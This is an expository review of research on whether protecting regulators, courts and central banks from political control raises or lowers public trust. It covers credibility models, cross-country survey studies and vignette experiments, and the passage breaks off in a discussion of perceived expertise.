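# Does Insulating an Agency from Politics Raise or Lower Public Trust in It?

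## What insulation is and why it might change trust

Many governments give some of their powers to bodies that elected politicians do not direct from day to day. Central banks set interest rates, courts settle constitutional disputes, and regulators decide whether companies may merge or how much a water company may charge. Insulation means the rules and practices that limit politicians' control over such a body. Supporters often expect people to trust an insulated agency more than one run by a minister. Critics expect people to resent officials they cannot vote out. Both could be right about different agencies, or about the same agency in good years and bad.

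### How governments insulate an agency

The usual tools for insulating an agency are long terms of office, limits on dismissal, a separate budget, and an appointment process that no single politician controls. Gilardi (2002), in *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies*, turned these and other legal features into a checklist of 21 items, each scored from 0 to 1. An agency head with a term of more than eight years scores 1, and one with no fixed term scores 0. A head whom nobody can dismiss scores 1, one who can be dismissed only for reasons unrelated to policy scores 0.67, and one whom the appointer can dismiss at will scores 0. Appointment by one or two ministers scores 0, while appointment by a mix of the executive and legislature scores 0.75. An agency funded from outside the government scores higher than one that depends on the treasury. The list also covers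 who can overturn the agency's decisions and who controls its staffing.

Gilardi averaged the items into an index for 33 regulators in seven West European countries. Italy's electricity and gas regulator scored 0.75 and Germany's medicines institute 0.21. The score was zero where a ministry did the regulating itself.

The index measures formal independence, the protection an agency has in law. Actual independence is how far the agency decides without political interference in practice, and it can be lower or higher than formal independence. Majone (1998), in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, gives an example of each. The first head of Britain's National Rivers Authority, a regulator formally separate from the environment ministry, allegedly resigned because a minister pressed him to be lenient with a textile firm near the minister's constituency. Germany's central bank,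 the Bundesbank, owed its independence to an ordinary law of 1957 that any parliamentary majority could have changed, yet it clashed openly with chancellors from both main parties.

*Biased politicians and independent agencies* (Pond 2021) offers a formal model of why politicians would leave such a law alone. In the model, voters cannot easily tell a good reform of an agency from a self-serving one. On issues where politicians are often biased, voters assume that any reform is self-serving and punish politicians for it. The agency stays independent mainly because voters distrust politicians, and its legal design matters less. Distrust of politicians may therefore produce independent agencies, as well as the other way round, so a correlation between the two does not show which causes which.

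Perceived independence is how independent people believe an agency is. It matters most for trust, because a dismissal rule that nobody has heard of can affect public opinion only by changing what the agency does.

### Trust and the attitudes people confuse with it

Trust here means a person's expectation that an agency will act competently and in the public interest. Researchers usually measure it with one survey question. At least three other attitudes are similar to trust, and studies that seem to conflict have often measured different attitudes. The questions below are illustrations that use a central bank as the agency.

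| Attitude | Meaning | Illustrative question |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Expecting the agency to act competently and in the public interest | How much do you trust the central bank? |
| Perceived legitimacy | Believing that the agency has the right to decide, and that even people who dislike its decisions should accept them | Should people accept the bank's decision on interest rates when they disagree with it? |
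| Credibility | Believing a particular promise or finding | The bank has promised 2% inflation. What rate do you expect in two years? |
| Support for independence | Approving of the rule that politicians should not control the agency | Should the government be able to tell the bank where to set interest rates? |

One person can hold almost any mixture of these attitudes. A trade unionist might think the bank will hit its 2% target, agree that parliament gave it the right to try, and believe it cares far too little about jobs, yet still rather leave interest rates to the bank than to the finance minister. That person scores high on everything except trust. Trust in the politicians who delegated the power is a separate attitude, and it can rise while trust in the agency falls.

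Different literatures also define these terms differently. The psychologist Tom Tyler (2006), in *Psychological perspectives on legitimacy and legitimation*, defines legitimacy as the property of an authority that leads people to believe it is appropriate, proper and just. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, divide legitimacy into a felt obligation to obey and a sense of trust and confidence, which makes trust a component of legitimacy. It helps to distinguish trust from legitimacy when discussing insulation, because a person might feel bound by a court's ruling while thinking the judges incompetent.

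### Credible commitment

The best-developed argument for insulation comes from economics, and it starts from the difficulty of making promises that people believe. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrate it with a flood plain. Suppose a government doesn't want houses built there and announces that it will never pay for dams to protect them. People build anyway, because they know that once the houses exist, the sensible and humane thing will be to build the dams, and the government then does so. Nobody has to be foolish or dishonest for the promise to fail, because keeping it will look like a mistake when the time comes.

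Inflation can work the same way. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, describe a government that dislikes inflation but gains when inflation turns out higher than people expected. A surprise can lower unemployment for a while. It also shrinks the real value of government debt: with about $1 trillion of US debt outstanding in 1981, each extra 1% of surprise inflation was worth roughly $10 billion to the government. In a simple version of their model, the government picks the inflation rate that makes this cost as small as possible:

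½π² − b(π − πᵉ)

Here π is inflation in percent, πᵉ is the inflation people expect, and b is the value of each point of inflation above what they expect. People have already formed their expectations when the government chooses, so it treats πᵉ as fixed. If b is 4, a small increase in inflation adds to the government's loss at a rate of π per point and reduces it at a rate of 4 per point, so the government raises inflation until π reaches 4. But people can work this out too, so they expect 4% and aren't surprised when they get it. The government ends up with a loss of 8 (half of 4 squared) and no gain from surprise to offset it.

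If the government could bind itself to zero inflation, and people believed it, the cost would be 0. But once people expect zero, a government that delivers 4% gets the full benefit of the surprise, and its cost is 8 − 16 = −8. Breaking the promise therefore lowers the cost by 8. People can see this, so they go back to expecting 4%.

Concern for its reputation might make the government keep its promises. Barro and Gordon suppose that after a broken promise people expect the bad outcome for one period, and the government loses 8 in that period. A government that counts next period's losses at 60% of today's sees a penalty of only 4.8 against a gain of 8, so it breaks its promise. With these numbers, their model gives 1% as the lowest inflation rate the government could credibly promise. The less the government cares about the future, the closer that rate gets to 4%. Majone argues for delegation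 because elections give politicians such short horizons and no parliament can bind the next one.

Suppose the government instead gives the decision to a bank that puts no weight on surprise inflation (b = 0). The bank minimises ½π² by choosing 0% inflation, and people expect 0% because they can see that the bank has no reason to choose anything else. The cost to society falls from 8 to 0, and unemployment is no higher than it was when inflation was 4%. Insulation matters because a government that could dismiss the banker or issue orders would bring b = 4 back into the decision, and people would expect 4% inflation again.

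Kydland and Prescott wanted simple policy rules that would be slow to change, and suggested that Congress could legislate them with a two-year delay before they took effect. The idea of appointing a banker who cares more about inflation than society does comes from Rogoff (1985), not the founding papers. In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, Rogoff showed that society can gain from such an appointment. He also found that the ideal banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation, because one who cared about nothing else would let employment swing too much after a large supply shock. The example above has no such shocks, which is why its zero-inflation bank looks perfect.

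Majone extended the reasoning to regulators. A company that has built a power station cannot move it, so a government may be tempted to win votes by forcing prices below cost. Investors who expect this don't build. A regulator independent of ministers can reassure them.

This reasoning explains why people would believe an agency's promise, but not whether they would trust the agency, and in the model either can occur without the other. Barro and Gordon's government shares the typical citizen's preferences, so the public could trust its intentions entirely and would still expect 4% inflation. Rogoff's banker is believable precisely because he does *not* share those preferences. A voter who worries more about jobs than prices might find the bank's promise wholly convincing and dislike the bank for it. The firm prediction is therefore that insulation makes promises more credible, which should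 lower expected inflation towards the target or raise investment. Any gain in trust has to come indirectly, if people like the results and credit the agency for them.

### Perceived impartiality

Fairness is a more direct route to trust. Research on procedural justice, the study of how people judge the way an authority makes decisions, suggests that people will accept a decision against their own interests if they think the process was fair. MacCoun (2005), in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, reviewed a large literature showing that people care a great deal about process. Tyler and Mentovich say fair decision-making consists of neutrality and voice (the chance to put one's case).

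On this view, people will see an insulated official as neutral because the official has nothing to gain from the next election. If so, insulation should raise trust most among people who lose from a decision or who voted against the current government. It might barely change trust among the government's supporters, who may have been happy with a minister in charge.

Tyler's *Governing amid Diversity* tested whether fair procedure raises the legitimacy of a national institution, the US Congress. In one telephone experiment, 502 adults in the San Francisco Bay Area heard about a congressional committee considering federal aid to hospitals that allow abortions. Tyler independently varied three things: whether the committee represented all points of view or mostly one side, whether it gave people a voice in its proceedings, and what it decided. He then tested whether a fair process made people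 more willing to vote for members of Congress who backed a policy they opposed. A second experiment, with another 502 people, used job training for disadvantaged African Americans. Together with a survey, the experiments supported the view that fair procedure raises legitimacy, and people of different ethnicity, income and ideology used much the same criteria to judge fairness. However, Tyler notes an earlier experiment by Jeffery Mondak on the US Supreme Court, in which changing the fairness of the procedure did not alter the Court's legitimacy.

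Even if Tyler is right, his result doesn't directly apply to insulation. The neutral committee in his experiment consisted of elected politicians, and it was neutral because of who sat on it, not because it was protected from voters. Insulation would raise trust by the same means only if people took it as a sign of neutrality, and they may not, especially if they think the experts all lean one way. Insulation could also weaken people's sense of voice if they feel that officials who need no votes have no reason to listen, though Majone points out that agencies can hold public hearings, which ministries often don't. So we can't tell from the theory of fair procedure alone whether insulation raises trust.

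### Blame shifting

Politicians may also delegate to protect themselves. The political scientist Morris Fiorina, quoted by Majone, argued in 1982 that legislators who delegate broadly can avoid or disguise their responsibility for the results. Blame shifting occurs when politicians are blamed less for a bad outcome because another body made or carried out the decision.

If delegation shifts blame, politicians should keep more of the public's trust after a bad outcome when an insulated agency made the decision, and the agency should lose some. Researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about insulation depending on whether they ask about the government or the agency. Delegation may fail to shift blame, since voters may blame whoever set up the agency, and experiments have tried to find out when they do. Majone accepts that avoiding blame is a motive for delegation but thinks it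 cannot explain why delegation in Europe was rare for so long and then became popular. He puts more weight on credibility.

### Resentment of power that voters cannot remove

Majone also provides the starting point for the case against insulation. He argues that elected politicians can transfer their powers to an agency but not their legitimacy, so the agency has to find some of its own.

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf starts from Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people, and distinguishes two kinds of legitimacy. In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (1998), input legitimacy comes from participation, and people should obey decisions because they express their own preferences. Output legitimacy comes from results, and people should obey decisions because they serve their common interest. An insulated agency gives up much of its claim to input legitimacy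 and has to rely on output legitimacy. Scharpf did not regard this as disqualifying. He includes independent courts and other checks that stop a majority from abusing its power under output legitimacy, and Moravcsik and Sangiovanni, in *On Democracy and “Public Interest” in the EU*, count him among those who see delegation to central banks and constitutional courts as normal and justifiable in a democracy. In a later essay in German, Scharpf went further and gave output legitimacy priority.

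Scharpf's distinction concerns the arguments that justify authority, so using it to predict survey results requires also assuming that people's attitudes follow those arguments. If they do, trust in an insulated agency should depend heavily on performance and drop fast when results are bad, with no election to give the agency a fresh start. Scharpf used the distinction in *No Exit from the Euro Rescuing Trap* (2014) to interpret a fall in trust in the European Union from 57% in September 2007 to 33% at the end of 2012. The European Central Bank also lost trust during the same crisis.

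Resentment should also grow as the agency becomes harder to overrule. Majone thought that if politicians could interfere freely, the agency would have no real independence and its promises no credibility, but that if they could hardly interfere at all, it might lose much of its legitimacy. He admired the German arrangement for mergers. The economics minister may allow a merger that the Cartel Office has blocked, but must first obtain the opinion of another independent body and face public criticism for the decision, so it seldom happens. The European Central Bank is an extreme case of insulation, since changing its status requires, with minor exceptions, a treaty amendment that every member state accepts. Majone was already warning about its "democratic deficit" in 1998. On this view, insulation may increase an agency's legitimacy up to a point and reduce it beyond that.

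The type of decision probably also matters. Majone wanted elected politicians to settle conflicts of values that extend beyond an agency's narrow task, as when an environmental rule eliminates jobs. People have most reason to question an agency's right to decide when a choice is distributive, meaning that it visibly benefits some groups at the expense of others. Some political scientists go further and argue that unelected bodies have strengthened populist parties. Voigt examines this claim in *Non-Majoritarian Institutions* but stresses that such bodies differ too much from one another for a single conclusion.

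### The comparison that would settle it

Governments do not insulate agencies at random, so a difference in trust between insulated agencies and ordinary ones may have other causes. In Gilardi's data, regulators of markets such as telecommunications and finance had far more formal independence than those responsible for food safety and medicines. A gap in trust between the two groups might reflect how people feel about phone companies and food. Comparing countries has a similar problem. Gilardi found less delegation where more parties and institutions could block a change of policy, and those political systems may differ in public trust for many other reasons.

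An ideal study would keep an agency and its decisions the same and vary only its insulation. It would randomly assign people to live under one of two versions of the agency. In one, the government could dismiss the agency's head and control its budget, while in the other the head would have a fixed term and the agency its own funds. Researchers would check that people had noticed the difference, then ask separately about trust in the agency, trust in the politicians, legitimacy, credibility and support for independence. They would ask after decisions that went well and decisions that went badly, and include both people who gained and people who lost. Tyler's experiments took a somewhat similar approach, because they varied the procedure and the decision separately.

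Nobody can run this comparison on a real central bank, and even the ideal version would miss any trust that an agency would earn by doing a better job. Holding decisions fixed isolates how people feel about insulation itself, but in the inflation example insulation is meant to change the decision, from 4% inflation to 0%. To capture the trust earned through better decisions as well, researchers would need a second comparison, in which each version of the agency makes its own choices and the public lives with the results.

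## Comparisons between countries

Countries differ in how far they protect judges and officials from politicians, and large international surveys ask people in many of these countries the same questions about trust. Researchers can therefore check whether people trust institutions more where they are more independent. Europeans do trust courts more in countries where the courts are more independent. The results for tax offices, police forces and health agencies are harder to interpret, partly because the studies measured satisfaction or trust in the government rather than trust in the agency.

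### Trust in European courts

*Public Trust in the European Legal Systems* (Garoupa and Magalhães, 2020) is the largest comparison of this kind. It uses 322,201 answers to the European Social Survey, from 173 national samples in 32 countries over 14 years. Respondents rated their trust in their country's legal system from 0 to 10. The paper measures actual judicial independence with an index from 0 to 1, which the political scientists Linzer and Staton built from eight indicators. A high score means that judges can expect to decide cases for themselves and that officials will carry out the decisions. Scores in the sample ran from 0.33 to 0.99, with Russia and Ukraine among the low scorers and Denmark, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom among the high ones.

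People trusted the legal system more in countries with more independent courts, after accounting for population, wealth, legal tradition and how reliably each country disciplined its judges. An increase of one standard deviation in independence (0.167 on the index) went with 0.55 points more trust, about a fifth of a standard deviation. At that rate, trust would be about 2.2 points higher in the country with the most independent courts in the sample than in the country with the least independent. That is a big difference on this scale, but few pairs of countries are so far apart.

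The estimate fell to 0.31 points when Garoupa and Magalhães also took account of each person's age, sex, trust in other people and trust in parliament. Trust in parliament was the strongest predictor. They concluded that independent courts are probably one part of a wider set of good institutions that leads people to trust the state in general. It's hard to say which estimate is closer to the truth. If good government as a whole makes people trust their courts, 0.55 exaggerates the effect of independence. But if independent courts make people think better of the whole state, including parliament, holding trust in parliament constant hides part of the effect and 0.31 is too low. The survey also asks about courts and parliament in the same block of questions, which pushes people towards similar answers and may shrink the 0.31 estimate further.

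Shielding judges from politicians can also shield those who behave badly. Garoupa and Magalhães quote two legal scholars, Ferejohn and Kramer, who observed that independence frees judges from pressure to ignore the law but also from pressure to follow it, and therefore add a measure of accountability. It uses country experts' ratings of how often judges responsible for serious misconduct are removed or otherwise disciplined. Trust was 0.33 points higher for each standard deviation of accountability, but only 0.06 points higher after the adjustment for personal characteristics and attitudes. Independence and accountability had a correlation of 0.80, so European countries do not seem to have had to choose between independent judges and judges who answer for misconduct. Other forms of accountability might conflict with independence. For example, having outside auditors review judges' work could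 give politicians a way to interfere.

The link between judicial independence and trust was stronger among people with more schooling. The paper's estimates imply that a standard deviation more independence went with about 0.28 points more trust among people with ten years of full-time education, and about 0.38 points more among people with twenty. Educated people trusted courts less than other people did where courts had little independence, and more where courts were very independent. Garoupa and Magalhães explain this by differences in awareness. Most people know little about how their country appoints or disciplines judges, and they can't credit the courts for protections they don't know about. Garoupa and Magalhães cite an American study by Wenzel and colleagues in which a state's method of selecting judges affected confidence in its courts only among the most educated.

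But educated people may simply care more about judicial independence. Garoupa and Magalhães acknowledge that more educated people tend to hold liberal democratic values, which presumably include this one. If information were the whole explanation, people who watched more political news should also have responded more strongly to independence, but they didn't. They did respond somewhat more to accountability, perhaps because a judge's disgrace is more newsworthy than security of tenure. Hours of television are a crude measure of knowledge, though, so the awareness explanation could still be right.

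The most demanding test controlled for lasting differences between countries, such as a national habit of trusting officials, by looking only at changes within each country over time. In this test, judicial independence had no clear effect on trust except among more educated people. This weakens the case that independence itself raises trust, but less than it might seem to, because judicial independence changes slowly and the study covered only 14 years.

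### Judicial councils

A parliament can set up a judicial council, though it cannot guarantee by vote that courts will be independent in practice. The council, made up of judges and political nominees, takes over decisions about running the judiciary from politicians, often including judges' appointments and discipline. The Council of Europe and the European Union pressed countries seeking membership to create judicial councils, expecting them to make courts more independent and better run, and thereby increase public trust in the courts.

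*Failed Expectations* (Urbániková and Šipulová, 2018) compares trust in the legal system in EU countries with and without a judicial council, using average results from 2004 to 2017 from Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion poll. In the nine countries without a council, 54% of people tended to trust the legal system, compared with 44% in the nineteen countries with one. Most of the countries that joined the EU from 2004 onwards have councils, and people there trust all their institutions less, so the paper also looks at old and new members separately.

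| EU countries | Trust the legal system | Trust parliament | Trust the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old members without a council (6) | 63% | 45% | 44% |
| Old members with a council (9) | 53% | 41% | 36% |
| New members without a council (3) | 37% | 24% | 28% |
| New members with a council (10) | 36% | 24% | 29% |

Among the new members, trust in courts did not visibly differ between countries with and without a council, although only three lacked one. Among the old members, trust in courts was 10 points lower in countries with a council. But trust in government was also 8 points lower in those countries, which suggests that much of the gap has little to do with courts. Courts were trusted more than governments by 19 points in old member states without a council and by 17 points in those with one. They were trusted more than parliaments by 18 and 12 points respectively, so some of the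 gap may still be specific to the courts.

Even that remainder may not be an effect of the councils. Urbániková and Šipulová warn that distrust may have come first, since a country with trusted courts has little reason to reorganise them. They could not test this because they lacked polls from before and after the councils were created, in many cases several decades ago.

They also drew on case studies of ten countries, which suggest that public confidence didn't rise because many councils never made the courts independent. Politicians took control of Spain's council, and scandals involving its leaders damaged Slovakia's council. Slovenia's had little effect on independence, and public confidence in Slovenian courts fell from 2007 until it was the lowest in the EU. Italy's council protected judges from the executive but was far less effective at making them accountable, which may have reduced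 confidence. The clearest successes were in the Netherlands and Ireland, where courts were already independent and governments mainly wanted better management. Trust in Dutch judges has stayed at around 70%.

A successful reform could also go unnoticed. In a 2013 Eurobarometer survey, 57% of respondents said that neither they nor a close relative had any experience with a court in the previous ten years. Urbániková and Šipulová think people judge courts mostly from media coverage, so to raise trust, a council would have to improve the courts and get journalists and the public to notice. This fits the awareness explanation for the survey results on independence.

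### Tax offices, police forces and health agencies

Many governments have moved services such as tax collection from ministries to semi-autonomous agencies, which make many of their own decisions while a minister remains responsible for the results. In *Autonomous Agencies, Happy Citizens?*, Overman (2017) tested whether this makes citizens more satisfied, combining the European Social Survey with an expert survey on the delegation of tax and police services in 15 countries. Overman considered whether agencies might raise satisfaction by responding better to what citizens want, by making commitments more credible, or by drawing blame away from the government.

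Overman found no support for the idea that autonomy affects trust through responsiveness or credible commitment. The result for commitment is unsurprising, since people can find an agency's commitments credible without feeling goodwill toward it. Semi-autonomous agencies are also a weak test of commitment, because a minister who is still accountable for an agency can probably influence it. The result might have been different for an agency with a separate budget and a head whom nobody can dismiss.

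Comparisons between countries give some support to the blame route. Where governments had delegated tax collection, dissatisfied taxpayers blamed the agency rather than the government, and they were less dissatisfied with the government than similar people in other countries. Delegation therefore seems to have helped politicians and hurt the agency. Experiments on blame test this more directly, because they vary who made the decision and keep the bad outcome the same.

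Meijer (2016), reviewing Overman's doctoral dissertation, *Great Expectations of Autonomous Agencies*, reports that citizens were no more satisfied in countries with more agencies. Meijer doubts that such data can show the effects of agencies. Post-communist countries often created agencies because their central bureaucracies already worked badly, so poor performance may have led to agencies rather than resulted from them. Timing may also matter. In seven of the eight sectors where governments began creating agencies before 1980, agencies were associated with a better-performing public sector. The bad results came mostly from sectors where governments adopted agencies later, perhaps because agencies were less suited to the work in those sectors.

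Gomez Diaz (2025), in *Trust, Crisis, and Delegation*, compared public health agencies in 28 European countries during the COVID-19 pandemic and found that trust tended to be higher where agencies had substantial independence from ministers. But trust was also relatively high where a strong ministry was in charge. Average trust was lower in countries with intermediate or overlapping arrangements.

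Gomez Diaz suggests that trust depends on clear authority as well as insulation and stable policy. If only independence mattered, the countries with strong ministries should have had the least trust. The role of clear authority makes sense in an emergency, when people may not know whom to believe if a minister reopens schools one week and the health agency advises parents to keep children at home the next. A government that wants more trust might do better to put either the ministry or the agency clearly in charge than to give the agency a little more independence and leave everyone unsure who decides. Majone, by contrast, thought an agency could lose legitimacy if politicians could hardly interfere with it.

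However, Gomez Diaz measured trust in the *government* rather than in the agencies. Independent agencies might have raised it because their advice seemed less political, in which case people probably trusted the agencies more as well. Or the agencies might have drawn anger over lockdowns away from the government, as the tax agencies did with complaints, and lost trust themselves. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. The comparison also uses national averages from only 28 countries, so a few trusting societies that happen to have independent agencies could account for much of the pattern.

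### Independence in law and in practice

A comparison between countries is reliable only if it measures independence well. Legal rules, such as those on Gilardi's checklist, are the easiest thing to measure, but they are a poor guide to how institutions behave. In *An Evaluation of Cross-National Measures of Judicial Independence*, Ríos-Figueroa and Staton (2012) examined 13 measures that researchers use for courts around the world. Measures of formal independence correlated weakly at best with measures of actual independence, and sometimes negatively. The formal measures did not agree strongly with one another either.

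This may be partly because politicians adapt to the rules. Ennser-Jedenastik's *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* examines about 700 top appointments to more than 100 regulators in 16 West European countries between 1996 and 2013, and argues that formal independence gives parties a strong incentive to appoint people who share their views. A minister who cannot direct or dismiss an agency's head has good reason to appoint a sympathetic one. An agency could therefore score highly on Gilardi's list and still look partisan to voters.

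The difference between independence in law and independence in practice helps to reconcile the two sets of findings on courts. Garoupa and Magalhães found more trust where judges were independent in practice, while Urbániková and Šipulová found no gain from a reform that often changed only the law. If a study finds that formal independence has no effect on trust, people may not value independence, or the law may not have produced it in practice.

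Measures of actual independence also have problems. Ríos-Figueroa and Staton point out that researchers use the term to mean either that judges decide according to their own views or that governments obey their decisions. Counting how often a government complies can mislead, because it may always obey a timid court that never orders it to do anything it dislikes. These measures also have larger errors and more missing data in poorer countries. A finding that holds across several measures may therefore be less solid than it looks, because the comparison leaves out many of the countries where the measures would disagree.

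Some measures also depend partly on what people believe. One of the 13, contract-intensive money, is the share of a country's money that people hold in forms other than cash. The idea is that people keep money in banks and other contracts only if they expect the law to protect it. It therefore partly measures confidence in legal institutions, so its correlation with trust in courts would be partly circular. Expert ratings have a milder form of this problem if experts judge a country's courts by their reputation. An index that combines several indicators, like the one Garoupa and Magalhães used, reduces random error but not a bias that the indicators share.

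### Whether trust comes first

Even if trust were measured perfectly, it might be a cause of independence rather than a result. In *Social trust and central-bank independence*, Berggren, Daunfeldt and Hellström (2014) compared 149 countries and found that central banks were more independent where social trust, the share of people who think most people can be trusted, was either low or high, and less independent in between. They suggest that low-trust countries most need an independent bank because people there don't believe politicians' promises about inflation. They also suggest that high-trust countries are most able to create one, because interest groups are less suspicious of reform, people more readily believe experts who explain its benefits, and those who expect to lose from it are more willing to believe promises of compensation.

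*Does social trust speed up reforms?* (2016), by the same economists, uses a questionnaire that asked central banks whether and when a reform had given them more independence from politicians. Between 1980 and 2005, 90 of the 149 countries made such a reform. In the economists' preferred model, a country with intermediate trust took about 22 years from 1980 to reform, while one with the highest trust took just over 16. In a simpler model that assumed a straight-line relationship, 20 percentage points more social trust, roughly the gap between France and the United States, shortened the time to reform by 8.8%. Among democracies, reform mostly came sooner as trust rose.

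These results mean that the choice of countries alone could determine whether independence appears to raise or lower trust in a cross-country study. Suppose independence had no effect on how people feel about a central bank, and people who trust strangers also tend to trust institutions. A survey of high-trust democracies would still show more trust where banks were more independent, because the most trusting societies had freed their banks first. A survey of low-trust countries could show less trust where banks were more independent, because the most distrustful societies could have the most independent banks.

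Garoupa and Magalhães partly avoid this problem for courts. In their data, people who trusted others also trusted the legal system more, but the 0.31-point estimate holds each person's trust in others constant. That adjustment cannot account for every effect of living in a trusting society, such as officials behaving better because their neighbours expect it.

Berggren and colleagues doubt that a monetary reform could change how far people trust one another, but they accept that it might affect trust in the central bank or the government. Trust in these institutions could therefore be both a cause and an effect of reform. Bad experience can also lead to reform. Daunfeldt, Hellström and Landström (2009), in *Why Do Politicians Implement Central Bank Independence Reforms?*, studied 132 countries and found that, outside the OECD group of mostly rich countries, politicians were more likely to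 give up control where past inflation had been unstable and where they faced a high chance of losing office. They found no such pattern within the OECD.

A central bank made independent after years of unstable prices, or a judicial council created to repair distrusted courts, may start with a poor reputation inherited from before the reform. A simple comparison between countries would then make insulation look worse than it is. Among long-established democracies, such a comparison probably makes insulation look better than it is, because well-governed, trusting countries find it easier both to create independent institutions and to respect them. The European result for courts is therefore more likely to overstate the benefit of independence. Following the same people or countries through a reform would remove much of this uncertainty. Studies of trust in the European Central Bank do follow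 countries over time, but the bank's legal independence hardly changed while trust in it did.

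## Experiments that tell people an agency is independent

Comparisons between countries can't rule out that trusting societies simply create more independent institutions, but experiments can. In a vignette experiment, each person reads a randomly assigned short description of an agency making a decision. The descriptions are identical except for one passage, for instance on whether politicians can dismiss the agency's staff. With hundreds of readers per version, the groups will be nearly alike in age, party and general trust in others. If their average ratings of the agency differ by more than chance would produce, the passage caused the difference.

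A longer description might make an agency look more thorough, whatever the text's content, so researchers usually give some readers neutral text of the same length. They usually also ask questions, such as how independent the agency seemed, to check whether readers noticed and believed the passage about its independence.

### Protected experts in American agencies

*Legitimizing Agencies* (Feinstein, 2024) describes the largest of these experiments, with 9,078 Americans, half of whom voted for Trump in 2020 and half for Biden. Feinstein, a legal scholar, wanted to test three claims that American lawyers make about what gives agencies legitimacy: experts whom politicians cannot punish, public participation, or control by an elected president.

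Each person read about one decision: a consumer finance regulator banning most loans with annual interest above 36%, the transport department limiting truckers to ten hours of work a day, or the environmental regulator letting power plants emit 10% more pollution. Some readers were also told that the agency must hire staff for their training, not their political views, and cannot fire them for disagreeing with political leaders. They learned that these experts had written the policy and a technical report explaining it. Other readers saw a passage on public comments or presidential control, neutral filler about how regulations work, or no extra passage. Everyone then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the decision was legitimate, a word Feinstein deliberately left undefined.

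| Extra passage | Payday loans | Truckers' hours | Power plant pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.31 | 5.52 | 3.39 |
| Neutral filler | 5.44 | 5.57 | 3.42 |
| Protected experts | 5.66 | 5.76 | 3.65 |
| Public comments | 5.59 | 5.68 | 3.56 |
| Presidential control | 5.17 | 5.53 | 3.59 |

The passage on protected experts raised legitimacy ratings by 0.19 to 0.23 points compared with the filler text. That is about an eighth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers vary. If we picked one reader of each text at random, the one who read about protected experts would give the higher rating about 54% of the time, counting ties as half.

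Feinstein added the filler group in 2023, a year after the other groups took part, so participants were not randomly assigned to read either the filler or the passage about experts. The group with no extra passage did take part in 2022. The effect is larger when measured against that group, at 0.24 to 0.35 points, but that group also read a shorter text. Both comparisons show an effect despite having different flaws, so the effect is probably real, though small.

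The agency's decision mattered much more than the passage on experts. People rated the pollution decision about two points lower than the others, roughly ten times the effect of the passage. Feinstein thinks this is because weaker pollution limits are unpopular. The passage raised legitimacy without any clear effect on whether people supported the decision. This fits the idea that legitimacy means accepting decisions one dislikes, though on this evidence insulated experts add only a little legitimacy.

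In the passage on presidential control, the president chose an agency head who shared his priorities, could fire that person at any time, and had called for the policy in a speech. Reading this passage had no consistent effect on ratings. It lowered the rating of the payday loan rule by 0.27 points compared with reading the filler, but by 0.14 compared with reading no extra passage, and the smaller difference could be due to chance. It made no clear difference to the ratings of the other two decisions.

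Party loyalty accounts for some of the inconsistency. Trump voters rated the trucking and pollution decisions 0.55 and 0.63 points higher when they read that Trump had influenced them, and the trucking decision 0.42 points lower when Biden had. Biden voters rated the payday loan rule 0.38 points lower when Trump was involved, but did not clearly give higher ratings when Biden was involved. With twelve combinations of voter, president and agency, a few of these differences could be due to chance.

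Feinstein's averages also allow a direct comparison between protected experts and presidential control. This may be the most useful one for judging insulation, because the two passages describe nearly opposite arrangements, are similar in length and went to readers in the same year. Protected experts scored higher by 0.49 points on payday loans, 0.23 on truckers' hours and 0.06 on pollution. The pollution difference is negligible, but the payday loan difference is about a third of a standard deviation, so insulation may look better when compared with open political control than with no information.

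However, people who read that the agency had invited public comments, spent months considering them and published a reply gave ratings only 0.07 to 0.09 points lower than those who read about protected experts. That difference is too small to tell the two passages apart. Americans may therefore reward any sign that an agency took care over a decision, including insulation.

The effect may be smaller among the wider public than in this sample. About 62% of participants had a university degree, and Garoupa and Magalhães found that the link between judicial independence and trust was stronger among people with more education.

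### Bundled treatments

The passage on protected experts describes three things that might each raise legitimacy: the staff are experts, politicians cannot punish them, and they explain their reasons in a report. Feinstein cites earlier experiments by the legal scholar Edward Stiglitz in which people found a decision about sharing out a resource fairer and more honest when the decision-maker had to give a reason. The report alone might therefore account for some of the effect. The staff protected in the passage are also ordinary employees, whereas much of Gilardi's index of independence concerns the agency's head.

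When a treatment bundles several features, the same result can fit very different explanations. The ratings below are invented. In every row, the gap between an agency with neither feature and one with both is 0.2 points.

| Explanation | Neither | Experts only | Protection only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only expertise matters | 5.4 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| Only protection matters | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
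| Protection matters, but only for experts | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.6 |

Feinstein's experiment roughly covers the outer two columns. To choose between the explanations, researchers would also need to test the middle two, which describe experts whom the president can fire for disagreeing and permanent staff with no special training. If only expertise matters, a minister could get the whole benefit by hiring good scientists and keeping control over them.

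One experiment comes close to testing the effect of expertise alone. Rimkutė and Mazepus (2025), in *Citizens' perceptions of the legitimacy of independent agencies*, gave 1,476 Dutch citizens a description of how the European Food Safety Authority, an EU agency that assesses food risks, had evaluated the weedkiller glyphosate. Some also read that the agency had relied on scientific experts, data of the highest standard and rigorous methods. This added passage was not about protection from politicians.

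It raised perceived legitimacy from 3.69 to 4.40 on a seven-point scale, nearly half a standard deviation and more than three times Feinstein's effect. Part of this increase is almost automatic, because one of the three questions in the legitimacy score asked whether the agency had evaluated the risks reasonably, and people had just read about its rigorous methods. But the other two questions asked about accepting the recommendation and trusting the agency, so the score doesn't only measure whether people had read the passage.

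A rough calculation suggests that perceived expertise could explain all of Feinstein's effect. In the Dutch experiment, the passage raised agreement that the agency follows high scientific standards by 0.96 points and legitimacy by 0.71, or about 0.74 points of legitimacy for each point of perceived expertise. When Feinstein gave the trucking vignette to a separate group, the passage on protected experts raised agreement that the agency had used its expertise by 0.30 points. At the Dutch rate, that increase would raise legitimacy by 0.22 points. The measured effect on legitimacy in the trucking vignette was 0.19 points compared with the filler and 0.24 compared with no extra passage.

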